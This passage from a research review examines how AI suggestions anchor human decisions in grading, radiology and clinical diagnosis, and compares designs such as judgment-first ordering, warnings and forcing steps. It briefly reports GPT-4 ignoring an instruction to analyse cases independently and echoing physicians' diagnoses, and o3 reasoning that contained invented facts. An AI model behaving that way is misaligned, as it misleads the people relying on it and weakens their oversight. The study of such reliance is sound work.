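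However, evaluators probably did not make this correction consistently, since they almost never lowered a grade when GPT-4 agreed with it. A consistent correction would have lowered many of those grades, because a generous grader's agreement suggests that the essay is slightly worse than the evaluator thought.

The Greek experiment compares an AI label with a human label for the same error, while the Ghanaian one compares harsher and more lenient suggestions from the same AI. The two results therefore do not confirm each other, although both can easily be read as evidence that people trust a strict AI.

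Essays have no single correct mark, but Awuah and colleagues could check the grades against how applicants did later. Applicants who passed the essay stage went to a day of interviews and teaching exercises, with assessors who had not graded their essays. Applicants were 17 percentage points more likely to get a job offer when GPT-4 alone decided who passed the essay stage than when humans alone decided. When humans decided with GPT-4's help, the gain was about 5 points and not statistically significant.

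GPT-4's advantage came partly from sending more people to interview. But among the 50 top-ranked applicants in each group, those ranked by GPT-4 were still more likely to get an offer, and its grades predicted interview performance better than the evaluators' first grades did. For this purpose, the evaluators gave GPT-4 too little weight, an error called automation neglect. Essays also took 13% to 17% longer to grade with GPT-4's help.

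One reason evaluators resisted the suggestions was that many applicants had also used AI. A detection program classified about 45% of the essays as AI-written, and evaluators were about 25% less likely to follow GPT-4's suggestion on those. The rubric did not tell them to penalize such essays, so they seem to have added a criterion of their own, as judges in Virginia did when they were lenient with young defendants whom the risk tool had scored as high risk.

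### When raters agree because they saw the same number

Without a fair mark to compare against, anchoring may show up only as less disagreement between graders. Suppose two teachers would give an essay 10 and 14 out of 20. If both see a suggested 16 and move halfway toward it, they give 13 and 15. If both see a suggested 6 and do the same, they give 8 and 10. The gap falls from 4 points to 2 in either case, so their closer agreement can't be used to judge whether the suggestion was good.

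Attali, Lewis and Steier (2013) observed this trade-off in *Scoring with the computer*, before language models could mark essays. They asked experienced raters to score essays from the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. When the raters could see an automated score, their own scores became more reliable but also more similar to the machine's.

Higher reliability benefits students if it means that their marks depend less on who reads their essays. But the researchers wanted human raters to judge what the software could not, such as an essay's content and higher-order qualities. A human score that has moved toward the automated one adds less of that judgment. Some large tests therefore have the human and the machine score each essay separately. Attali and colleagues also found that a finer, 18-point scale made scores more reliable, and using such a scale does not require showing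 raters the machine's score.

When raters work independently, the errors of strict and lenient raters partly cancel out across a class or an exam board. If they all move toward the same model's scores, and that model marks too high, as Qwen-flash did, their marks rise together. A second marker who has seen the same score will not reveal the problem.

Records of how often teachers change AI marks cannot show whether those marks anchor them. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian exam-practice platform where researchers can observe how often users override AI marks. But users who leave a mark alone may have agreed with it or never checked it. Trials of marking tools may also exaggerate how carefully teachers check AI marks. The 12 instructors who tested the tool in *CoGrader* (2025) adjusted or overrode 64% of its scores and comments, and most reported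 checking its factual claims against the students' reports, but they knew that researchers were studying their marking.

Teachers can change many of an AI's suggested marks and still be strongly anchored by them. In the Greek experiment, a teacher who raised the harsh 5 to a 6 would count as overriding the AI, but the student would still be two points below the fair mark.

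## Asking for the human judgment before showing the AI's

A marking program can record what a teacher would have given without its suggestion only if the teacher enters a mark before seeing the AI's. This order is the most direct defence against anchoring, because the AI's mark cannot influence one already given. The teacher can still move toward the AI's mark afterwards, so it protects only the first mark.

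In the full procedure, a radiologist opens an X-ray and the patient's history while the AI's output is hidden. The radiologist records a decision, such as "no treatment needed", with a confidence rating, and the program locks the entry. The program then shows the AI's estimate, such as an 82% probability of pneumonia. The radiologist keeps or revises the decision and gives a reason either way. If radiologists had to give a reason only when they disagreed with the AI, agreeing would take less work, and the form would push them toward the AI's answer.

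An AI's view also seems to influence people less when they see the rest of the evidence first. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with product ratings, an AI summary influenced people more when it came before customers' reviews than when it came after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position.

### Second readers and separate scores

Radiologists have used a version of this order since the late 1990s, when computer-aided detection programs for mammograms were introduced as "second readers". The radiologist was supposed to read the images unaided, then turn on the program's marks and look again at the marked places. They could add a finding after seeing a mark, but they were not supposed to withdraw one because the program hadn't marked it. A radiologist who followed this rule might raise more false alarms because of the program but would not abandon a cancer they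 had already found because of it. The arrangement relied on discipline, since a hurried radiologist could turn on the marks early.

Vara, the program in the German screening study, partly enforces this order. Its alerts appear only after the radiologist has found nothing, but the radiologist can see its "normal" tag before reading the image.

Large testing programmes keep the human and AI judgments completely separate. For the GRE, a human rater and a computer program score the same essay, and the rater doesn't see the program's score. If the two scores differ by too much, a second human scores the essay. Many breast screening programmes similarly have two radiologists read each mammogram, and some have a third person settle disagreements.

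Suppose a teacher would give an essay 11 and a program suggests 14. If the teacher scores first and then sees the suggestion, they record 11, see the 14 and may settle on 13. They have to weigh the program's score against their own earlier answer. With separate scoring, neither score changes, and another person decides the final one. That person has no earlier answer to defend, but can still anchor on the 11 or the 14 if they see it before deciding.

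Separate scoring costs more because it needs another professional for each disagreement. It also misses any error that the human and the program share. A hospital needs neither arrangement for cases it can safely give to either a radiologist or the AI alone. In the CheXpert calculation, giving the case to one of them alone was the better choice for most cases.

### Risk estimates before and after a first answer

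*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared asking people for their own risk estimate before showing them the algorithm's with other ways of presenting the algorithm's estimate. Online, 1,156 participants estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. Each participant judged 40 cases.

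The researchers scored each estimate as 1 minus its squared distance from the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of 50% always scores 0.75.

| Condition | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the tool | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the tool's estimate at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judgment-first order: first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
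| Judgment-first order: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Estimate at once, then the true outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People without the tool did no better, or barely better, than someone who answered 50% every time. Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the tool's estimate gave the best results of any format, though the tool alone still did better. Neither filling in the tool's estimate as the default answer nor explaining which facts had raised or lowered it gave significantly different results from simply showing the estimate.

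Telling participants the true outcome made their estimates worse. After seeing the first outcome, many began to answer 0% or 100%, as if they had to say whether the event would happen rather than how likely it was.

Asking people for their own judgment first had an advantage of only 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations over simply showing them the estimate. A difference that small could be statistically significant only if the test treated thousands of estimates as independent, even though each person made 40 of them. The evidence for the advantage is therefore weaker than it looks.

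Participants' first answers, which they gave without seeing the tool's estimate for that case, were almost as accurate as the answers of people who could see it. These first answers already showed about 70% of the total improvement over unaided people. Green and Chen suggest that participants learned from the tool's estimates on earlier cases. They may have learned how high a typical risk is, for example.

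Asking for the human judgment first also reduced a racial difference. When participants saw the estimate at once, they went above it on average for Black defendants and below it for white ones, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. When they made their own judgment first, the gap was 0.6 points. But participants still could not tell when to trust the tool. They did not rely on it more when it was more accurate, and those who rated it as more accurate had tended to see it perform worse.

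*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) found no gain in accuracy from having people record their own answer before seeing a risk assessment tool's estimate. It also found no racial difference in how people used the tool. The 531 online participants judged whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be arrested again within three years. After 14 practice cases in which they learned the outcome, they judged 25 more with the tool's help. About half saw its estimate beside the description of the offender, and the others answered first.

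The researchers had expected the tool's estimate to influence people more when they saw it at the start, but it influenced them more when they answered first. When participants answered before seeing the estimate, their first answers were on average 18.8 percentage points away from it, and their final answers were 13.3 points away. When they saw the estimate at the start, their final answers were 16.1 points away.

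Fogliato and colleagues conclude that participants did not anchor on the tool, meaning that seeing its estimate at the start did not increase its influence. People who gave their own judgment first still clearly moved toward the estimate, with an average weight of advice of 0.37. One possible reason that showing the estimate at the start did not increase its influence is that a number is easier to skip beside a paragraph of text than when it appears alone before a second question. The second question may also suggest to people that they should change their answer.

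Accuracy on the yes-or-no question was almost the same with the judgment-first order (57.6%) as without it (57.4%), and the tool's accuracy was about 66%. The second answer added about eight seconds to each case. The practice cases might explain why these participants gained nothing while Green and Chen's gained a little. If the tool helps mainly by showing people what typical risks look like, people who have already learned this from the practice cases have less to gain.

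### Radiologists who rarely changed their answers

Professionals can react very differently from online participants. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. An AI gave its confidence in every finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers.

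The triangle allows a comparison like the one at the cutoff in Virginia's sentencing worksheet. A finding at 61% confidence is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, but only the finding at 61% gets a triangle. The triangle raised the chance that radiologists reported a finding by an estimated 24 percentage points when they saw the AI's output immediately, and by 11 points when they gave their own judgment first.

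The triangle probably didn't cause most of those 11 points, because radiologists in the judgment-first group almost never changed an answer after seeing it. The 13-point difference is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's influence on the other group. The triangle mattered mostly for non-critical findings. When the AI flagged one, radiologists reported it 76% of the time if they saw the output at once and 65% of the time if they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%.

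The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer made little use of it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and when the AI's answer differed from theirs, they kept their own about 95% of the time. They may have been defending their first answers, or they may have thought reopening a finished case was not worth the trouble.

This resistance helped or hurt depending on whether the AI was right. The clearest figures are for findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree, because the correct answers were most reliable there.

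| | AI output shown at once | Judgment-first order |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

At these rates, asking for the radiologist's judgment first raises accuracy by 4 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. At that error rate, radiologists would be right 94.0% of the time if they saw its output immediately and 92.3% of the time if they answered first.

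With so few radiologists, these differences could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 91% and 90%, but it is a poor measure of skill here because only 7% of the findings were present, so marking every finding absent would have scored 93%.

Answering before seeing the AI's output did not measurably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although their times varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. But those who answered first called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. If a hospital adopts this order, its staff may stop looking at the AI's output.

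*Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, a study of physicians by Yin and colleagues, gives stronger support for asking for the human judgment first. The physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses. They performed best when the AI's advice came after an initial diagnosis, less well when it came with the clinical information, and worst without advice. Those who had diagnosed the case first were also better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Yin and colleagues attribute this to more thorough work on the case and more attention to the AI's reasoning. But thinking aloud may have encouraged both, because it is hard to skip steps while explaining your reasoning to a researcher.

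### GPT-4 as a first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with a language model. Seventy American physicians worked on up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that had special instructions for joint diagnosis. In one group, the physicians saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. GPT-4 could also compare the two analyses and critique each diagnosis.

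| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing GPT-4's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

Physicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored about 3 points higher than those who answered first, but the difference is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, those who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). GPT-4 was more accurate than the unaided physicians, so limiting its influence by having them answer first was likely to lower their scores.

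Answering first also took longer, an average of 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when GPT-4 answered first. Excluding six participants who had not followed the procedure raised the average to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than in the other group.

Part of the disadvantage may come from a flaw in the design. GPT-4 received the physician's answers together with the case, with instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's own list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% when it had not. A physician who sees a diagnosis repeated may take it for confirmation. The software should therefore withhold the physician's answers from the model until the model has produced its own.

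Asking for the human judgment first also fails if people give a careless first answer because they expect to revise it, as may have happened in the trial of GPT-5 with kidney specialists. Everett and colleagues found no sign of this in their study, where physicians' first answers were about as good as those of physicians who worked on the same cases without AI in an earlier trial.

In the recidivism experiment, Fogliato and colleagues did not tell participants that only their second answers would count toward the bonus, so that participants would take their first answers seriously. A court or hospital could not keep such a rule secret for long, so it would have to make the first answer count too, for example by including it in performance reviews.

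### Anchoring on one's own first answer

Writing down a first answer creates a new anchor. If a teacher gives an essay 11, then sees the program's 14 and has good reason to accept it, the 11 may still keep the final mark too low. The veterinary radiologists' behaviour fits this explanation, but the study could not test it because nobody knows what they should have answered after seeing the AI's output.

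*Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial, which did not involve AI, of whether reviewers' first scores anchor their revised ones. In the trial, 108 computer science researchers reviewed an invented paper. The control group saw an animated chart with a strong result. The other group scored the paper after seeing the chart frozen on its first frame, where the result looked weak. The experimenter then blamed a technical fault, had this group reload the page and invited them to revise their scores.

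Both groups had now seen the same paper. If reviewers anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below the control group's.

| | First score | Revised score | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores were not significantly lower than the control group's on either measure. The gap closed completely for the quality of the evaluation, which the frozen chart affected most directly, and by about three quarters for the overall score.

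This is encouraging but doesn't rule out anchoring. Liu and colleagues measured differences by the chance that a random reviewer from the control group gave a higher score than one from the other group, where 50% means no difference. For overall scores, this chance was 59% before the revision and 50% after it, but the plausible range for the second figure is 40% to 61%, so the whole original gap could have remained. The result for the evaluation score is firmer, though more than half of that gap could still have remained.

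The reviewers also could change their minds unusually easily, because they received a corrected fact and the mistake was not theirs. An AI suggestion that contradicts a radiologist is only another opinion about the same image, and accepting it means admitting an error. The reviewers also had no colleagues watching, and Liu and colleagues note that people may defend a first position more firmly when others can see it. A recorded first judgment that managers can inspect might therefore be harder to give up than the first judgments in this trial.

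### What a recorded first judgment adds

Even where asking for the human judgment first does not improve accuracy, it leaves a record of what each person thought before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the Stanford trial, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw GPT-4's analysis and fell in 12. Those 12 could not have been counted from the final answers alone. Physicians gained 102 points in the cases that improved and lost 13 in those that got worse.

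A court, hospital or school could use the same kind of record to count corrections and harmful switches as correct answers become available. It could also see how often staff already agreed with the AI. The Dane County researchers could learn this only by withholding the risk score from judges in half of the cases. First judgments can also help test whether oversight works, because a reviewer whose first answers are no better than chance is not providing much of a check.

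*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 answers from 27 people who had disagreed with an AI on reasoning puzzles. The odds that they adopted the AI's answer fell by 42% with each one-point increase in their confidence in their first answer, measured on a five-point scale. That is sensible only if confident people are more often right, which an organisation can check if it records both first answers and confidence.

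The record may also affect who gets blamed for a mistake. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues described a lawsuit to 282 people acting as jurors. A radiologist had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 74.7% sided against the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's output, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

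The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, and the radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times. The jurors seem to have treated the first reading as a sign of care. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein describes the choice for radiology practices as a trade-off between longer reading times and lower legal liability. A hospital could have a good legal reason to ask for the radiologist's judgment before showing the AI's, even if doing so didn't help patients.

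A revised judgment doesn't by itself show that the AI influenced the person, because people would revise some of their first answers even without a suggestion. An organisation can estimate how many by withholding the AI's output in a random sample of cases and asking for a second answer anyway.

First judgments may also become less independent over time. The participants in Green and Chen's experiment learned from the tool within 40 cases. A teacher who has seen thousands of a program's marks may start to mark like the program even before seeing its suggestion. If the program is too generous, the teacher's first marks may become too generous as well. Comparing them with marks from teachers who have never used the program would reveal the change, which would look like close agreement if they were compared only with the program's marks.

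## Changing what the screen shows and how long people have

Asking for the human judgment first changes when people see an AI suggestion. Designers can also change what appears beside it, how exact it looks, how long people have to consider it, or whether it appears at all. A good design makes people reject more of the wrong suggestions without rejecting too many of the right ones. Studies that include only wrong suggestions cannot show whether a design does this, because anything that makes people trust the AI less will make them reject more of those. As with asking for the human judgment first, the overall effect on accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

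### Confidence scores and accuracy cues

A program can show how sure it is of each suggestion, or remind users how accurate it is in general. The Lahore team tried accuracy cues and traffic-light colours in its second trial, in which 72 physicians worked on six written cases. Physicians cannot identify the wrong suggestions from a reminder of overall accuracy, and they can do so from the colours only if the program marks those suggestions red.

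*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites earlier work showing that neural networks are often wrong when they report high confidence and right when they report low confidence. In the study's own experiment, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. How much that confidence mattered depended substantially on the quality of the AI's explanation.

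People may also respond to an AI's confidence score without making better decisions. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of a breast cancer tool, users agreed with the AI less and took slightly longer when it showed a low confidence score, but their diagnostic performance did not change significantly. High scores had no significant effect on agreement or time. The low scores seem to have made users more cautious in general rather than better at spotting mistakes.

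*Engaging with AI* (2025) had more encouraging results. Participants used an AI first without extra support and then with one of several additions to the screen. Those who saw the AI's confidence followed its suggestions more when they were right and less when they were wrong. Asking people to rate their own confidence made no significant difference, perhaps because they could not relate that confidence to the AI's accuracy.

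### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments with students and online participants. Participants classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased by judging which of two cell colours was more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 pictures and was wrong on 10, all of which had the same 60:40 mix of colours. The table compares these 10 with the pictures that had the opposite mix, which were about as hard but which the AI labelled correctly.

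| What participants read about the AI | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on the opposite mix, when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 5% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 6% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 6% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 3% |
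| Experiment 3: warning, but no AI help | 4% | 13% |

The first two experiments suggest that adding a one-sentence warning, which takes almost no effort, can prevent many errors. But in the third experiment, the same general warning used in the second had almost no benefit while the AI was on. It is also uncertain whether "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct", because the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

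The warnings did little harm here but may do more on harder tasks. People could do this task very well alone, so they lost little by ignoring correct advice. Across all 60 pictures in the third experiment, participants made errors on about 6% with the AI and 3% without it. They would have done best to ignore the AI, so even a warning that only lowered reliance would have looked like a success.

In the first experiment, participants who received no information about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22% on average. This was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's estimate, but they still made the most errors. They needed to know where the AI went wrong. A warning that named the problematic mix of colours would have given them information they could act on. The COMPAS warnings also lacked such information.

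Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off and asked participants to classify more pictures alone. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning made errors on 24% of the mix the AI had mislabelled, compared with 15% for those who had used it with a warning and 6% for those who had never used it. The researchers conclude that the warning reduced the spread of the AI's bias to its users, but the difference between 24% and 15% was not statistically significant, so the evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests.

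### More time for doubtful cases

If people anchor because they stop adjusting too soon, more time should reduce anchoring. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, first posted in 2020, Rastogi and colleagues tested this by asking online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. In the first experiment, 47 participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early.

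In the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, which helped cut its accuracy from the promised 85% to 58%. Participants disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

This result is less encouraging than it first appears, because extra time apparently helped people catch only the errors that the researchers had introduced by reversing predictions, where the facts about the student pointed to the opposite outcome. The accuracy figures imply that the AI was also wrong on 7 of the 28 predictions that the researchers had not reversed, and extra time did not make people reject more of those.

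Collins also suspects a mistake in this experiment's chart because 10% disagreement is so low, and he notes that the one reported test of the effect of time barely reaches significance. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance or publish their data, so nobody can check whether another reasonable analysis would give the same result.

The second experiment, with 479 participants, gave people more time only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked, so they had a chance to correct it. They were again told that the AI was 85% accurate, but its accuracy in the test was 60%.

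| Group | Correct, all cases | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if unsure and 10 if sure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time for doubtful cases had almost no effect by itself. Decisions improved when the screen also showed whether the AI's confidence was low or high, but no group saw the confidence label without the change in timing, so the label may account for the whole improvement.

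The gain in total accuracy was also small. The AI was unsure and wrong in about 10 of the 40 cases, so getting 7 percentage points more of those cases right than the 18-second group should have raised total accuracy by almost 2 points. It rose by only 0.4, so participants lost most of the gain on other cases. This fits Collins's finding that, across the groups, people who followed less wrong advice also followed less right advice.

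Participants who got extra time for doubtful cases without an explanation agreed with the AI's confident predictions 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the groups with constant or random timing. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long pauses on those doubtful cases made the AI seem worse than it was.

The false accuracy claim makes these results hard to apply elsewhere, because telling participants the true figure of 60% might have reduced their reliance on the AI without any change in timing. Collins suspects that if the AI really had been 85% accurate, the researchers would have found that people followed it too little.

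### Precise numbers and ranges

A suggested mark of 13.7 looks better founded than one of 14, and people may stay closer to it. *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias* (Shu, 2018), a University of Minnesota dissertation, tested this in a hiring task. Online workers saw the personality scores of 40 employees and rated from 0 to 100 how likely each was to avoid misconduct at work. Of the 1,045 participants who also saw a predicted rating, some saw an exact figure (such as 64.8) and others saw it rounded to the nearest ten (60).

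Ratings were about 0.6 points closer to the exact figures than to the rounded ones, a statistically significant but tiny difference given the average distance of about 10 points. Rounding itself may explain part of the difference, because it can move a prediction by up to five points. Someone who bases a rating on the personality scores will tend to end up further from a rounded number than from an exact one, even if both influence them just as much. Precision did not affect how closely the ratings rose and fell with the predictions, and it did not make the ratings more accurate in general.

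Rounding therefore seems a poor remedy for anchoring. Weaker anchoring might not even have been desirable in Shu's task, since people who saw predictions gave slightly more accurate ratings than people who did not (a correlation with actual conduct of 0.41, compared with 0.38).

Unlike a single number, rounded or not, a range shows how uncertain a suggestion is. If a marking program shows "12 to 16" for one essay and "6 to 20" for another, the teacher can see that the second suggestion deserves much less weight.

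*AI, Take the Wheel* cites earlier work in which people made better decisions with an estimate and a range than with an estimate alone. But ranges help only if they are wider when the program's estimate is more likely to be wrong, and a teacher could still anchor on the middle of the range. Shu did not test ranges, so the small effect of rounding is weak evidence about how well they would work.

### Explanations

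Explanations have had mixed results in medicine, though in principle they should let people check the AI's reasoning and catch its mistakes. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two.

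One common type of explanation is a map that highlights the parts of an image that influenced the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant, and by then the surgeons were looking at the same scans for the third time. A surgeon can agree that the highlighted areas are the right ones and still not know whether the AI's conclusion is correct.

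Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants' average confidence rose from 3.61 out of 5 after they saw the AI's answer to 3.81 after they read its explanation, but their accuracy did not improve further.

In a radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw only its diagnosis, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 14.2. Part of the gain came from GPT-4 itself being more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, and seeing the reasoning did not visibly help radiologists reject GPT-4's errors.

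*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) provides the best evidence that physicians can use an explanation to tell good advice from bad. Physicians saw the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and a record of the tools it had used, then ranked its final output against others. The published rates imply that the output was wrong about 205 times and right about 109 times. Physicians ranked it first in 49 of the wrong cases (24%) and 104 of the right ones (95%). They made significantly fewer errors of trust than with a version of the model that did not use tools.

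In 50 cases, physicians rejected the reasoning because it was circular or contained invented facts, and they then ranked 49 of the final outputs second or third. A record of tool use lets them check, for example, whether a cited result exists. But ranking is easier than ordinary practice, because a second answer can expose a mistake that a physician with only one answer would miss. A high ranking also does not show that the physician would have used the output for a patient.

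*AI, Take the Wheel* cites research suggesting that explanations help more when they show where and why the AI might fail than when they describe its reasoning in general. This fits the tissue experiments, where people knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but not which samples it got wrong.

### Steps that force people to think

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgments. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes how designers have added them to AI tools. For example, a program might require the user to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the AI's.

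In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after clicking a button, making their own choice or waiting 30 seconds.

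The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove. The last row is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | With a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Cases where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing steps raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. This is better than if people had trusted the AI less in every case, but when the AI was wrong, people with the forcing steps still did much worse than people with no AI. The two effects cancel out when the AI is wrong in about 21% of cases. This AI was wrong in 25%, so the forcing steps barely changed overall accuracy. If the AI had been wrong in only 5% of cases and people had responded the same way, the steps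 would have lowered overall accuracy by about 4 points.

People also dislike forcing steps. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions*, the steps that reduce over-reliance most are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. A radiologist who has to justify every agreement with an AI may start typing the same sentence each time, which takes time without prompting any thought. Reflection has limits even when people cooperate. In *Engaging with AI*, asking people to reflect on the AI's reasoning made them more critical, but they still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

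### Evidence without a verdict

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a more radical design, called "evaluative AI", that removes the suggestion and keeps the evidence. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia would ask the program which features of the X-ray support that diagnosis and which count against it, and could then ask the same about heart failure. The program might rule out unlikely diagnoses or propose new ones, but it would not need to recommend one.

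*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, in which the program gives an answer and then the reasons for it. Showing both sides directly counters the selective recall that may underlie anchoring, but it does not remove every anchor. If the screen lists five findings for pneumonia and one against, the radiologist can easily guess the program's answer.

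Results are mixed on whether people decide better when they see evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes an earlier study in which they did, and took no longer. Its own experiment added a group without AI and a group that saw both recommendations and evidence. Participants saw evidence only if they asked for it, and they made little use of it. Their decisions did not improve significantly.

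Any design that relies on people's curiosity can fail when someone is confidently wrong, because they have little reason to ask for the evidence against their own view. Weighing evidence also takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* notes that decision-makers may prefer the easier option.

### Showing the suggestion only in selected cases

A program can also hide a suggestion that is likely to do harm. The meal experiment gives a rough threshold. Compared with having no AI, seeing the suggestion and explanation at once added about 32 points when the AI was right and subtracted 41 when it was wrong. If people responded the same way in every case, showing the suggestion would help on average whenever its chance of being wrong was below about 44%, and the program should hide it otherwise.

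The AI in the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues would often have failed this test. Its confident predictions were right 70% of the time, which implies that the rest were right about 50% of the time, about as accurate as chance. Hiding those less confident predictions would have removed little information, and might have worked better than giving participants 25 seconds to resist being anchored by them.

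The CheXpert experiment suggests a similar rule for X-rays. A hospital could show radiologists only the very low probabilities, since those were the ones that helped them. But radiologists would soon learn that a blank screen means the probability was not very low, so the blank itself would suggest that the condition may be present.

Vara's alerts avoid some of this problem because they appear only when a radiologist has found nothing but the program has rated the image suspicious. The German screening study did not compare these selective alerts with showing Vara's rating for every image, so we can't tell from it how much the selectiveness contributed.

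The table below sets the designs side by side. A dash marks an effect for which there is no separate figure.

| Design | Who was tested | When the advice was wrong | When the advice was right | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence score beside the advice | Users of a breast cancer tool | –; less agreement overall | –; no significant change in performance | Slightly longer |
| Warning about AI errors | 616 students and online participants | Errors fell by 16, 13 and 3 points in three experiments | Almost no change, on an easy task | One message at the start |
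| More time for doubtful cases, with confidence shown | 479 online workers | 7 points more correct when the AI was unsure | Losses on other cases cancelled most of the gain | None on average, compared with equal time for every case |
| Rounded instead of exact numbers | 1,045 online workers | –; ratings 0.6 points further from the number | –; no general change in accuracy | None |
| Map of the image areas that influenced the AI | 35 neurosurgeons | – | –; 0.8 points more correct overall, not significant | – |
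| Step-by-step reasoning instead of a bare diagnosis | 101 radiologists, including groups with other formats | Followed about as often | –; 7 points more correct overall | About 190 words to read instead of 60 |
| Reasoning with a record of tool use | Physicians ranking AI outputs | Ranked first in 24% of cases | Ranked first in 95% of cases | – |
| Forcing steps | 199 online workers, including groups without them | 19 points more correct | About 5 points fewer correct | A click, an extra answer or 30 seconds |
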